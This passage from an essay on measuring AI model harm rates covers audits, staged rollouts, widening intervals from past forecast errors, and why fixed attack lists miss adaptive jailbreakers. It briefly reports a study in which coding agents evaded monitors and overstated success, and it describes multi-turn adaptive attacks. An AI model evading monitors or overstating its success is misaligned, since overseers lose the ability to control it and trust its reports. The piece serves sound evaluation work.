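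An audit covers only the replies in the log, and its results still include the grader's mistakes. Williams and colleagues applied the same graders before and after the release, so their comparison shows how well the simulation predicts the rate of flagged replies, which could be quite different from the true harm rate when the behaviour is rare. An audit also comes too late for people the model has already harmed. A company can limit this harm by first giving the model to a random 1 percent of accounts. Because these accounts are a random sample, their harm rate estimates the rate all accounts would have experienced in that period, as long as accounts don't influence one another. The interval has to treat each account as a cluster, since one persistent user can elicit many harmful replies.

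Outsiders can audit real use only where someone has published it. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitors and of overstating success in around 2 percent each. A binomial margin for each rate would be about 0.3 percentage points, but it has no clear meaning for coding agents in general because the sessions were not a random sample of all coding sessions. They came from a public dataset and from the agents used at Zhang's organization, Transluce.

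The evaluator can also allow for shift by widening the interval based on past errors. Among the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, the largest error was a factor of 21 and the next largest about 3.5. If the next forecast's error is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in a ranking with these 20, it has a 19 in 21 chance (about 90 percent) of being no larger than 3.5, and a 20 in 21 chance (about 95 percent) of being no larger than 21. For the harassment forecast of 36.5 per 100,000, the 90 percent interval would be 10 to 129 per 100,000 and the 95 percent interval 1.8 to 756.

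These intervals are wide, but they reflect the method's record more accurately than 29 to 46 does. They depend on the assumption that future errors will be like past ones. That could be too pessimistic, since OpenAI has corrected the software that probably caused the largest error, or too optimistic if the next model differs from the last by more than GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2.

Without a record of past forecasts, the evaluator can instead state how much of live traffic might be unlike anything in the pool. If that share is at most 0.1 percent and the rest behaves as in the pool, the live rate can exceed the pool's by at most 100 per 100,000, which would happen if every unfamiliar request got a harmful reply. This allowance hardly matters for a harm rate of 3 percent, but it is larger than most rates like those in OpenAI's study. Nobody has a good way to show that the share is below 0.1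 percent.

### Attackers don't draw from a list

None of these methods gives a rate for determined attackers. An attacker reads the model's reply, changes the request and tries again, so the next prompt depends on how that model answered the last one. Those prompts don't exist when the evaluator makes the list. Once an attack works, the attacker also has good reason to repeat it and share it. Even if the model hasn't changed, a live audit might find ten successful attacks per million messages one week and a thousand the next because somebody posted a working jailbreak.

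The GPT-6 Astra system card shows how a fixed list of attacks can mislead. OpenAI assembled prompts that attacker models had written to break earlier GPT models, and reports how often each model refused, with 95 percent confidence intervals. The older models did worse, which OpenAI says is expected because the attackers had targeted them. A new model has an advantage because the prompts weren't written to break it, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that. OpenAI made half the prompts with an attacker it hadn't used in training, to check whether the model had only learned to resist familiar attackers.

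The same card also reports a test with attackers that adapt over several turns, in which the model succeeds at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. An evaluator can build a design-based interval for this kind of test by filling the pool with harmful goals instead of prompts and recording whether a fixed attacking program achieves each sampled goal within a fixed budget. A random sample of goals then gives a valid interval for the share of the pool that this program can achieve within that budget. A better program or a larger budget would give a higher share, and the interval does not limit how much higher.
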